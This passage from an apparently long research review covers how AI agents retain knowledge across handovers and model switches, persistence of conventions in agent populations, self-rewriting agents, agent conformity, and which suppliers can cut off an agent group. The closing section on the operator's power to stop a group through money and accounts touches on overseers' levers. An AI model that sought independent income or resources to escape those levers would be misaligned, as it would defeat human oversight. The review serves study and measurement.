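| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
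| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

The chains learned more slowly than the single agents. For four of the six models, the chain ended about where the single agent stood after four games. On average, the chains were still improving at the eighth game.

The loss was largest in worlds that a model could only just learn. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 points in worlds that the single agent won within two games, 0.62 in worlds it first won in the third or fourth game, and 1.01 in worlds it won later or never. Weaker models lost most in worlds that were easy for the strongest models. A better model therefore still has the problem, but on harder tasks.

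People may do better than AI agents. In a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, which Liu's design follows, chains of eight people learned video games about as fast as individuals who could play without limit. But each person had two lives instead of one, and Liu's agents never met the same layout twice in a row. Nobody has tested people on Liu's worlds.

### Three possible causes

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: the agent changes, information about past games has to fit into 300 characters, and each writer has seen only the previous note and one game. Liu ran two more chains to separate the effects of these differences. In the first, each new agent got the complete record of earlier games instead of a note. In the second, each new agent still got only a 300-character note, but the agent writing it could read the complete record.

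The total loss is then the sum of three differences:

- **Change of agent:** the single agent's score minus the score of the chain that passes on the complete record.
- **One compression:** that chain's score minus the score of the chain whose writers can read the record.
- **Repeated compression:** that chain's score minus the score of the ordinary chain.

Liu ran both extra chains on the ten worlds where each of three models lost most.

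| Model | Total loss | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing the agent did not measurably reduce performance. With GPT-6 Astra, the new agents did slightly better, possibly because the record contained what had happened but not the earlier agents' mistaken guesses. Letting the writer read the record recovered 82% and 70% of the loss for the two strongest models. It recovered only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, because that model was also worse at summarising a full record.

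Choosing the worlds with the largest losses probably exaggerates the size of the losses, since some will be large by chance. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record had a smaller effect but still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 61%.

### Why notes written from notes lose more

Losses can compound when each agent rewrites the previous agent's notes. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewriting keeps 90% of what matters. After eight rewritings, 0.9^8, or about 43%, is left. If the eighth agent can work from the original record instead, its note keeps 90%.

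The real rate was close to this. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes had a fact right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. Each agent also learned from its own game, which kept the notes from shrinking towards nothing. A missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time, and a wrong one was corrected 16% of the time. If each new note gains about 14% of the facts the previous one lacked and loses 11% of those it had, the share of correct facts should settle near 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%. In Liu's data, the share rose from 30% after the first game to 50% by the fifth and then stayed there.

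The chain therefore loses some facts and fails to discover others. Suppose a lamp is dim in the second game, when the right setting is 3, and bright in the fifth, when the right setting is 7. Neither observation means much alone, so neither writer mentions the lamp, and no later agent can compare the two. A writer with the full record can make that comparison. With GPT-6.1 Sol, writers who had the full record stated 47% of the facts correctly in the high-loss worlds that Liu graded, compared with 24% in ordinary notes.

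Longer notes helped for a similar reason. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chain scored 1.65 with 300 characters, 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500. The last score is slightly above the 3.47 it reached with 300 characters and access to the record. Notes written from notes can therefore work well if they are long enough to include observations that nobody understands yet. Changing the instructions helped little. Asking the writer to revise the old note raised the score only to 1.98, and asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57.

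### When code, tests and logs pass to the successor too

In Liu's main experiment, the successor gets only the note and can't replay an earlier game. An agent that takes over a programming task also gets the code and can rerun a test. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much this helps. They interrupted a Qwen3.6-27B agent working on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. They did this at up to three points per task, such as the first edit or the first test result, which gave 181 handovers. The table shows the share of handovers after which the successor solved the task, with the median number of actions and tool results in brackets.

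| Successor | Files only | Files and full log | Files and summary | Files and structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (same model) | 46.4% (99) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5% (49) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3% (175) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

Without notes or a log, the successor could often still solve the task, but it had to repeat tests and work out again why files had changed. The full log raised success significantly for all three models, while notes did so only for Devstral. In 61 of the 181 handovers, the inherited code was already correct and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 where work remained, success was 14–24% with files alone and 24–28% with the best kind of handover. These results compare kinds of handover with each other, not with an uninterrupted agent, so they don't show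 how much a handover preserves.

Code can't replace every kind of note. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), agents switched between several unfinished tasks. Each task kept its own copy of the code, yet the agents solved fewer tasks than they did without switching. The code didn't show which requirements were finished or what the agent had decided earlier. In one run on Click, a Python library, an agent added a later feature but left an earlier requirement unmet.

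On long projects, however, a fresh start can help. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on rebuilding three programs from ProgramBench, with budgets of up to 20 hours of agent time. It compared an agent that resumed the same conversation after every stop with a chain of new sessions that took over the existing code. The new sessions made faster early progress on all three programs, with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. On the program that displays differences between files, the GPT-6.1 Sol chain also finished clearly ahead. As its conversation grew, the resumed agent kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement.

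This agrees with Anchan and Sen's finding that the benefit of a fresh context can outweigh what is lost in a handover. But Lyu and colleagues chose the three tasks because they were hard for a single agent. The agents could also run the original program at any time, so a new session could rediscover much of what it had not inherited by running tests. Liu's result is a better guide to work in which past evidence is hard or impossible to collect again, such as a long experiment or a conversation with a customer.

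### When the successor is a different model

A model can do worse when it inherits a different model's work than when it starts from scratch. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through 500 software repairs. They used a weaker and a stronger model from each of two families, Claude (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol). The second model received the edited files, either alone, with the full history, or with a summary written by the first model. The figures below are the percentages of repairs that passed, averaged over seven switching points.

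| Switch | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Full history | Summary | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weak to strong | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT, weak to strong | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude, strong to weak | 54.6 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT, strong to weak | 63.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 75.4 |

A strong model that took over from a weak one did worse than if it had started from scratch, whatever it inherited. For the Claude pair, continuing from the full history cost $1.61 per task, while starting again would have cost $0.90, including the cost of the weak model's discarded work. When the weak model took over from the strong one, the history helped, and removing it lowered the pass rate by about 5 points.

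*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry on DeepSWE, a test with longer software tasks. Kimi K3 alone solved 73.5%. When Kimi started and handed over to the much cheaper Qwen3.8-27B 45% of the way through, the pair solved 72.6% at less than half the cost. When Qwen started and Kimi took over at 75% of Qwen's usual run, they solved 37.2% with the history in Kimi's context and 50.4% with it in a log file that Kimi could search. A log file lets the successor look things up in the complete record without having to read all of it.

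One reason for the asymmetry may be that models copy habits from the history they inherit. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models between linked sessions of shopping, travel planning and web search. When shopping with its own history, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned budgets and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the smaller model's history it did so hardly more often. The larger model completed an average of 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the smaller model's full history and 29.9% with summaries, which showed less of the smaller model's behaviour. When the smaller model inherited the larger one's history, it completed 28.6% with the full history but only 14.7% with summaries.

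The pattern remained when the researchers compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, so inherited mistakes can't fully explain it. Their remedy is to summarise the weaker model's sessions and pass on the stronger model's sessions unchanged.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that switching models for only the last turn of a dialogue changed success rates by between −8 and +13 percentage points.

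### Moving a memory to a new model

There is a fair amount of evidence on changing models in the middle of a task, but much less on what happens when a provider retires a model and another takes over a memory built up over months. The closest experiment is in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026). It simulated 50 sessions with a user and, at session 30, replaced the model that maintained the memory. The model that answered questions stayed the same. The researchers compared how many of the facts stored by session 8 were still there at session 50 in this run and in a control run with no replacement.

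The effect of replacing the model depended mainly on whether the model rewrote the memory. In a system where the model managed its own notes, replacing GPT-6 Luna with the older GPT-4o mini lost an extra 18% of the stored facts, while the opposite replacement saved 21%. But a newer model wasn't always better. In a system that repeatedly condensed its memory, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5 lost an extra 64%. In systems that searched a store of original passages or separate items, replacing the model changed the result by at most 3 percentage points. However, an agent may still fail to find a stored fact, and several of the search systems often returned outdated values.

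A new model can also use lessons that another model wrote. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents short general lessons from other kinds of programming task. The table shows average success on three tests.

| Model using the lessons | No lessons | Another model's lessons | Its own lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 51.5% | 51.8% (DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8% (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3% |
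| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% (GPT-5 mini) | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% (GPT-5 mini) | 41.3% |

Models gained between about a tenth and all as much from another model's lessons as from their own. These shares are very uncertain because the gain from a model's own lessons was at most 3 points. Most of the useful lessons were about working methods, such as testing a change before submitting it, which may transfer more easily between models than detailed knowledge of one project.

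*Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a similar result for correcting speech transcripts. On one dataset, notes written by a MiniMax model lowered Claude's word error rate from 6.68% to 6.08%, and Claude's own notes lowered it further. On clean recordings, where there was little to correct, notes made no difference or made the transcripts slightly worse.

All these experiments replaced the model behind a single agent, not behind a whole working group, where knowledge of who knows what could also be lost.

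### How to measure retention at a handover

These studies suggest a protocol that an experimenter could use with a single agent or a group:

1. Generate rules or records at random, so that the knowledge can't come from the model's weights. Check that the model fails without them and succeeds when it gets them in writing. Otherwise a low score may reflect a lack of ability.
2. Have the agents work through several episodes that share the same rules but differ in their details, and save the complete record.
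3. Test four conditions on the same new episodes: a newcomer with nothing, a successor with whatever the predecessor left, a successor with the complete record, and an agent that has worked continuously from the start. If files pass to the successor, add a newcomer who gets only the files.
4. Repeat the handover several times, because a single one can't reveal losses from notes written from notes.
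5. Measure partial progress, tokens and number of steps as well as final success. KC and Budathoki would have missed most of the effect if they had counted only solved tasks.
6. If the model changes, run the newcomer and the continuous agent with both the old and the new model.

The retention formula then uses the continuous agent's score instead of the score before replacement. For GPT-6.1 Sol in Liu's main experiment, retention is (3.77 − 1.96) ÷ (4.41 − 1.96), or 0.74. The score of the successor with the complete record shows whether the loss came from the notes or from the change of agent.

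The test needs many separate tasks. Liu used 56 worlds with three chains in each, and the 95% interval for GPT-6.1 Sol's loss still ran from 0.31 to 0.96 points. If we treat the other scores as exact, retention could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.87.

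## Can a population keep learning while its members are replaced?

A handover usually loses something, but over many replacements a population may also gain something at each step and end up knowing more than any of its past members did. Studies of this question sometimes run three outcomes together:

- **A pattern persists** if later members keep doing what earlier ones did, whether or not it is useful.
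- **Knowledge persists** if later members can still use something true that earlier ones learned.
- **Performance improves** if later members get better results than earlier ones.

A pattern is the easiest to demonstrate, because an observer only has to see the same behaviour after the original members have left. Demonstrating the other two requires a task where some answers are better than others.

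### A false belief passed through generations

In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell planted a false belief in small groups of people and then replaced the members one by one. They used an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Without outside influence, people judged that it moved about 4 inches. The experimenters' collaborators, posing as ordinary participants, said 15 to 16 inches, and newcomers partly went along with them. The exaggeration lasted for several rounds after the last collaborator had left, but it shrank quickly. Jacobs and Campbell attributed the decline to each newcomer guessing a little lower than the people they had learned from.

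MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations*, thought the planted belief had been too extreme and narrow to last. They repeated the experiment in a larger room with two wider ranges, 9–15 inches and 15–21 inches. Groups had four members, and one member was replaced after every 30 judgments. The table starts with the first generation that had no collaborators.

| Generation | Mild belief: average guess | Guesses still in range | Extreme belief: average guess | Guesses still in range |
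|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 in | 91% | 15.9 in | 63% |
| 4 | 9.9 in | 72% | 8.2 in | 5% |
| 8 | 7.3 in | 27% | 6.5 in | 2% |

Groups that had never met a collaborator averaged 4.6 inches in their eighth generation. If we use that as the newcomers' score in the retention formula, retention in the fourth generation was 0.72 for the mild belief and 0.27 for the extreme one. By then, nobody in the group had met a collaborator, assuming the longest-serving member left each time. But the light never moved, so both beliefs were false and the groups had retained no knowledge. The figures are rough because there were only two groups per condition.

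A group's arbitrary procedures last longer through turnover when they don't make its task harder. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which three people, without talking, each named a number so that their numbers would add up to a target. Some groups started with a complicated procedure for choosing numbers and others with a simple one. As members were replaced, the groups with complicated procedures switched to easier ones by the fourth generation. The groups with simple procedures kept them for all eleven generations, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

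### How turnover can add knowledge

Newcomers can also correct what a group believes. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, shows how with a simulation of an organisation whose members and official doctrine learn from each other:

1. Reality consists of 30 yes-or-no questions. Each of 50 members starts with random beliefs about them and has no opinion on some. The organisation also has a "code", a list of official answers, which starts out blank.
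2. In every period, a member who disagrees with the code on a question adopts the code's answer with probability p₁.
3. The code learns only from members who are right on more questions than it is. If k more of them reject its answer to a question than share it, the code keeps that answer with probability (1 − p₂)^k.
4. Each member leaves with probability p₃ per period, and a newcomer with random beliefs takes the vacant place.

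Suppose p₂ is 0.5 and five members have more correct answers than the code. If four of them reject one of the code's answers and one agrees with it, k is 3 and the answer has a 12.5% chance of staying in the code.

Without turnover, learning stops once everybody agrees with the code, because nobody is then right on more questions than the code is. If members learn quickly, this happens while the code still contains many errors. A newcomer can restart learning. Suppose the code is right on 24 questions and the newcomer on only 10. The newcomer soon adopts most of the code's answers but happens to keep one correct belief where the code is wrong. The newcomer is now right on 25 questions, so the missing answer can enter the code.

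Moderate turnover raised the code's knowledge when members learned quickly from the code (p₁ = 0.9), but turnover lowered it when they learned slowly (p₁ = 0.1), because people left before they had learned much or contributed anything to the code. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later simulation that adds other features of real organisations, also found low turnover beneficial.

On average, the newcomers in March's model know less than the people they replace, but they help because their beliefs differ from everyone else's. Copies of one AI model share its beliefs, so to get this benefit an operator would have to bring in different models or give newcomers different evidence.

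The organisation in March's model also never loses knowledge, but real ones do. Levitt and March (1988) describe organisations as storing lessons in routines, which can outlast the people who learned those lessons. But Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that American shipyards in the Second World War retained only about 75% of their production knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would have about 3% of its knowledge left after a year (0.75^12). Peter Thompson later used better data on the same ships and estimated a much slower loss. These estimates cover knowledge lost for any reason, so they don't show how much was lost because people left.

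### Three agents and a decaying store

Text that agents keep rewriting can outlast both its authors and its original copy. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents a shared store and a way to send messages, but no memory. The agents started afresh every cycle with a prompt to explore and play, so in effect the whole membership changed each time. Letters and digits in a stored entry became likely to change at random after about three cycles, and the system deleted the entry after about 16.

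Each of the ten runs lasted 100 cycles and produced between 75,000 and 149,000 words, about as much as a novel. Some invented names stayed in use for almost an entire run. To last all 100 cycles, a name had to survive at least six rewritings, because no single entry lasts longer than about 16 cycles. The agents also developed different ways of using the store. In some runs they kept adding to a few long entries, while in others they wrote new entries each cycle and read them in the next. In two runs they created hundreds of descriptive titles and often read only the titles, which did not decay while the entry existed.

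To look for structure beyond single words, Jones and Hauert turned each passage into a vector representing its meaning and measured how often similar sequences of passages recurred. In all ten runs, sequences more than 15 cycles apart were more alike than in randomly shuffled versions of the same text.

This is good evidence that patterns persisted, but the agents had no task, so the experiment could not show that they had kept useful knowledge. Filling in the same template every cycle would also produce recurring sequences, and agents in some runs did use such templates. The most practical habit, naming entries after the current cycle, may not have been inherited. Every prompt stated the cycle number, so new agents could have reinvented it each time.

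Jones and Hauert suggest giving the system a task to measure retention. They also plan runs with slower decay or none. Until they complete those runs, it remains unclear whether decay encouraged the agents to maintain their culture or only made that harder.

### Agents that live, die and leave texts behind

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, added the requirement that agents keep themselves alive. Twenty agents started with 50 units of energy each on a 50-by-50 grid. They lost energy over time, gained it by eating and could use it to create offspring, which inherited a slightly altered version of the parent's personality. An agent died when it ran out of energy or reached the age limit of 100 time steps.

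Agents could also leave texts, called artefacts in the paper, on the grid for others to read, edit, carry away or destroy. These included greetings, lists of food locations, plans for sharing energy and rules for the group. Each agent's own memory was limited to a short note to itself, so most of what the population learned had to survive in artefacts or messages.

The experimenters ran five populations under each of eight conditions, for up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages for six of the conditions.

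| Condition | What was different | Steps survived | Artefacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Scarce food, brief guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Creative | Prompt encouraged creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| No motivation | Prompt gave only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Long memory | Agents saw the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food and long memory | 419 | 3.7 |
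| Inert | Agents couldn't read artefacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |

The creative populations collapsed after about one lifetime because the agents wrote constantly but rarely looked for food or reproduced. The core populations lasted more than 16 times an agent's maximum lifetime, so anything that remained from the founders at the end had passed through many generations.

To measure cumulative development, the experimenters had a Claude model judge which earlier artefacts had influenced each new one, then linked these judgments into family trees. In one tree, notes about first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to a protocol for sharing energy and finally to a master plan that included maps of food from other artefacts. The longest line of descent averaged 175 artefacts in the core populations and 102 in those with abundant food. The lines stayed short when agents couldn't read artefacts,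 which is unsurprising because this removed the main way to build on earlier work.

The paper concludes that agents with abundant food rarely built on earlier artefacts, but their populations had only a quarter as much time to do so. Their longest line grew by about 24 artefacts per 100 steps, compared with about 10 in the core populations. The difference in total length may therefore come from how long the populations survived.

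Long lines of descent also don't prove that the artefacts were useful. A greeting copied from another greeting extends the line as much as an improved map does, and the judges gave most artefacts a novelty score of zero. Agents did follow path markers left by others to find food, which is some direct evidence of use. But the populations that couldn't read artefacts survived longest, even though their agents helped each other least. *TerraLingua* suggests that this was because they had less to process. The paper therefore shows that patterns persisted and that agents elaborated on them, and it gives examples of agents passing on useful knowledge. It doesn't show that this knowledge helped the populations survive longer.

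### Inventions that reach the best agent

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from agents that rewrite their own software. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), agents changed the program around a language model, including its tools and working methods, but not the model's weights. Each round, the system picked two parent agents from an archive, favouring those that solved many tasks and differed from the others. Each parent's program changes and its records of a task it had failed went into a common pool. Each parent then used the pool to write a new version of itself, and the archive kept every version that worked.

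The comparison system, based on the Darwin Gödel Machine, picked one parent at a time and showed it only its own record. It ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, so both systems produced 60 agents. The table shows the results on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified.

| | Shared experience | Separate lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent's score | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| Ancestors of the best agent | 17 (28.3%) | 9 (15.0%) |
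| Ancestors of the five best agents together | 18 (30.0%) | 16 (26.7%) |
| Key tools in the best agent, out of nine | 8 | 5 |

With separate lineages, agents in other branches discovered the four tools that the best agent lacked. One of these tools appeared in the ninth round but never reached the best agent. Such lineages don't strictly die out, because the archive keeps their members and the system could pick them again, but their discoveries cannot pass into a more successful branch.

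The ancestor counts overstate the difference. With shared experience, an agent has two parents, so its list of ancestors grows faster even if the second parent contributes nothing useful. Across the five best agents, the two systems also drew on almost the same number of ancestors. The main difference was that sharing combined many contributions in one agent, which the tool count shows more directly.

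The gain in performance is probably real, but its size on SWE-bench is uncertain. The scores of 71.0% and 56.7% probably come from different sets of tasks, because 71.0% isn't possible on 60 tasks and 56.7% isn't possible on the full set of 500. The third-best agent with shared experience scored 63.3%, which would be 38 of 60 tasks, compared with 34 for the best agent from separate lineages. The gap was larger on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, where the scores of 88.3% and 68.3% correspond to 53 and 41 of 60 tasks.

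Weng and colleagues also ran their best agent on other GPT and Claude models, where it still outperformed the original agent running on the same models. The improvements survived the change of model because they were in the agent's program. Knowledge persisted and performance improved in this study, but the system had a reliable test for selecting agents, which most populations lack.

### Adding members or adding memory

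An operator with a fixed budget can enlarge a group or help it remember more. Wu and colleagues studied both on research tasks, in separate experiments. They ran 100 tasks with and without their memory system. They then varied team size from one to seven agents on 16 tasks, always with memory. The first two columns show the change in the average task score, out of 100.

| Model | Adding memory | Going from one agent to seven | Token use, seven agents against one |
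|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.5 | +1.1 | 6.4× |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.4 | +1.3 | 6.7× |
| Qwen3-next-80B | +10.7 | +14.8 | 6.2× |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.6 | −0.6 | 5.0× |

Memory and extra members brought similar gains, which were small for every model except Qwen3-next-80B. The extra members used a lot of tokens. Wu and colleagues report how many tokens their memory system used compared with other memory systems, but they don't compare it with a team without memory, so they don't show how many extra tokens memory required. The two columns also cover different sets of tasks. A better experiment would run small and large teams, each with and without memory, on the same tasks and with the same number of tokens.

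Wu and colleagues base their own conclusions on a "lifelong" score, which was between 4 and 19 points higher with seven agents than with one. But half of this score is for communication, and it is an average of running averages, which gives early tasks more weight. With 16 tasks, the first counts 54 times as much as the last. A measure of learning should give later tasks more weight, because the team has no experience to draw on in the first task.

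No agent left during these experiments, so they did not test whether the knowledge would survive turnover. On coding tasks with Qwen3-32B, teams whose agents kept private memories scored 49.7, those with one common store scored 46.8, and those without memory scored 49.2. Wu and colleagues think private memories worked better because each agent's lessons fitted its own role. This could be a difficulty for groups whose members are replaced, because private memories are the easiest to lose when an agent leaves.

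### When a bad convention persists

The processes that preserve useful knowledge can also preserve bad conventions. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code. Unlike an outdated note, this kind of convention grows stronger each time an agent follows it.

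In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured when a group stays with an opinion that its members wouldn't otherwise favour. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, usually in groups of 50 agents. One agent at a time saw what all the others currently supported and chose a side. It had no memory of earlier choices and got a new random name each time.

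Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. The probability that an agent chooses A was close to

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own preference for A.

When β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A with a probability of 60%, so the group drifts towards A. But if 90% of the group supports B, m is −0.8 and the probability falls to 6%. The group then settles with about 96% of its agents supporting B, against their own preference. De Marzo and colleagues derive the value of h below which such a state can last, which is about 0.27 for β = 2. If the agents' preference for A is stronger than that, the group always returns to A.

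The formula predicts that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with an OpenAI model. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the less favoured side. For most groups, the formula correctly predicted whether they would stay there or recover.

They also tested whether a shift lasts after its cause is removed. They added agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, then later took them out. When the choice was between two opinions about gender, 35 of these agents switched the group from one opinion to the other, and the group kept its new opinion after they were removed. When the opinions were about energy sources, even 225 of them had no lasting effect. Physicists call the first result hysteresis, meaning that the group's state depends on its history as well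 as on present conditions.

De Marzo and colleagues call such states "misaligned", but they mean only that the group holds the opposite of the position it would reach from an even start. Most of the opinion pairs have no agreed right answer, so the experiments show that a pattern persists, as Jacobs and Campbell's did, but don't test knowledge or performance. They also don't show that agents would keep using a method that visibly failed. In Weick and Gilfillan's groups, people soon gave up procedures that made their task harder.

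Replacing the members wouldn't correct this kind of convention. The group's memory is the list of current opinions, and a new copy that reads the list before choosing will usually join the majority. Jacobs and Campbell's newcomers each moved the group slightly back towards the natural judgment, but here the majority's influence can prevent that entirely.

It might help to have some newcomers choose before they see what the others think. If agents choosing alone always pick A in the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, the formula implies that the majority for B collapses once about one choice in ten comes from such an agent. Nobody has tested this remedy in these experiments, and it works only if the model's own preference is better than the convention. If the model tends to choose the inefficient function on its own, fresh copies will choose it too, and the group needs a different model or a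 test of the code's speed.

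## What does a group depend on, and who can withhold it?

A group of AI agents can keep everything it has learned and still stop working if someone cuts off its model, servers or money. How exposed the group is depends on how much it needs the resource, who controls it, whether that party is free to withhold it, and how quickly the group could get it elsewhere. Sociologists worked out these distinctions for people and organisations long before AI agents existed.

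### Dependence and power

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, described party A as more dependent on party B the more A needs something B controls, and less dependent the more easily A can get it elsewhere. The difficulty of switching also matters, so an alternative that takes three months to set up offers little protection. The parties can be individuals or groups, and the theory applies readily to a company that runs a group of agents.

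Emerson then defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and equated it with A's dependence on B. B has this power even if B never uses it. A model provider that has never threatened a customer could still impose a higher price if the customer had no other provider to switch to.

Dependence is usually mutual. Suppose a start-up's dependence on its model provider is 9 on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10, while the provider's dependence on the start-up is only 1 because it has thousands of customers. The provider then has a power advantage of 8. If the customer were so large that the provider's dependence on it was also 9, neither would have an advantage, but each could still seriously harm the other.

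The weaker party can make the other's demands less painful to meet. For example, a customer can redesign its work to fit a provider's new terms. Emerson called this cost reduction. It leaves the dependence unchanged, as he pointed out, so the customer is just as exposed when the terms change again.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, built a theory of organisations on this idea, known as resource dependence theory. An organisation depends heavily on an outside party if a resource meets three tests:

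- **Importance.** The resource makes up a large share of what the organisation uses or sells, or the organisation can't function without it.
- **Discretion.** The outside party can decide who gets the resource and how they may use it.
- **Concentration.** Few other parties supply it.

Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a cheap resource can still be critical. A group might spend $9,000 a month on a model and $20 on the account that holds its code, yet losing either would stop its work. A supplier's discretion over who gets the resource also matters, because some suppliers can't choose their customers. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, gives the example of electricity, which every organisation needs but the electric company can't simply refuse to sell. The company therefore has little control over its customers, although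 a power cut would still stop their work.

Nienhüser judged resource dependence theory well supported by studies of human organisations, but noted that it doesn't predict when an organisation will comply with a supplier and when it will resist. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) discusses the criticism that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. For groups of agents, the theory is most useful as a checklist of what a group depends on and who can withhold it.

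### Eight resources and their suppliers

The table applies the three tests to the main resources a group needs.

| Resource | Who can withhold it | Effect of withdrawal | Discretion and alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Model provider, or a government that regulates it | Every agent using the model stops | Providers have wide discretion. Other models exist, but switching replaces every member |
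| Computing power | Cloud company or owner of the machines | The group shrinks or slows down, and with no computing power no agent runs | Easy to replace for a few small models, hard for thousands of agents |
| Energy | Electric company or data-centre owner | The machines stop | Electric companies have little discretion. Work can move to another site |
| Money | Operator, bank or payment company | Paid services end one after another | The operator has almost complete discretion |
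| Accounts and permissions | Website, code host or licensing authority | Agents can still reason but can't act | A new account may require a named person, and some licences have only one issuer |
| Communication channels | Messaging or network company | Agents can no longer read each other's work | Usually easy to replace if the agents know where to meet |
| Data | Publisher, customer or database owner | Agents get no new evidence | Public data often has several sources, private records often only one |
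| Shared store | Company that hosts it | Agents lose whatever isn't in their contexts | Easy to replace with a backup elsewhere, perhaps impossible without one |

If a group loses its communication channel, its agents can all keep working, but only independently. The group loses the gain from coordination, which was about 10 points in Wang and colleagues' network task.

Money can buy most of the other resources, so the operator who pays the bills is usually the most powerful supplier. An operator can stop a group by closing one payment account, unless the agents have income of their own.

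An agent may be able to do a job and still need somebody's permission to do it. Permissions are easy to overlook because they are not physical objects. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counts rights as resources, including trademarks, licences to operate machinery and access to investments open only to approved investors.

### Users and the companies that host their agents

The people who use agents also depend on suppliers. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) studies how access to agents affects the distribution of power. It compares users by whether they have agents, how good the agents are and how many they can run. Dependence makes each of these differences matter more. A large company whose agents fail can return the work to its staff. Somebody who can't afford a lawyer and relies on an agent for legal forms may have no substitute, so an interruption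 would harm them more.

Most users reach a leading model through a provider's servers. This saves them the cost of running it themselves, but the provider controls access and can change the model they use. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, which anyone can download and run. Sharp and colleagues argue that this removes only one constraint, because users still need computing power and engineers. They don't consider either approach inherently fairer.

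Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has almost no discretion, in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense, over their use, because it cannot recall the file from everyone who has copied it. Users then depend on whoever owns the machines that run the model. This is often an improvement, because many companies rent out machines while only one hosts a particular closed model, though a user may still be unable to rent enough of them.

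Sharp and colleagues also identify cloud companies, software platforms and financial institutions as gatekeepers, since an agent needs their systems to do most useful things. They argue about how these dependencies could develop but don't measure them. They also predict that governments may restrict foreigners' access to advanced agents, as they already do with computer chips, perhaps by allowing only weaker versions to be exported. By the time this version of the paper appeared in August 2026, the US government had gone further and barred foreigners from two models altogether.

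### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and, according to Fortune (2026), also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

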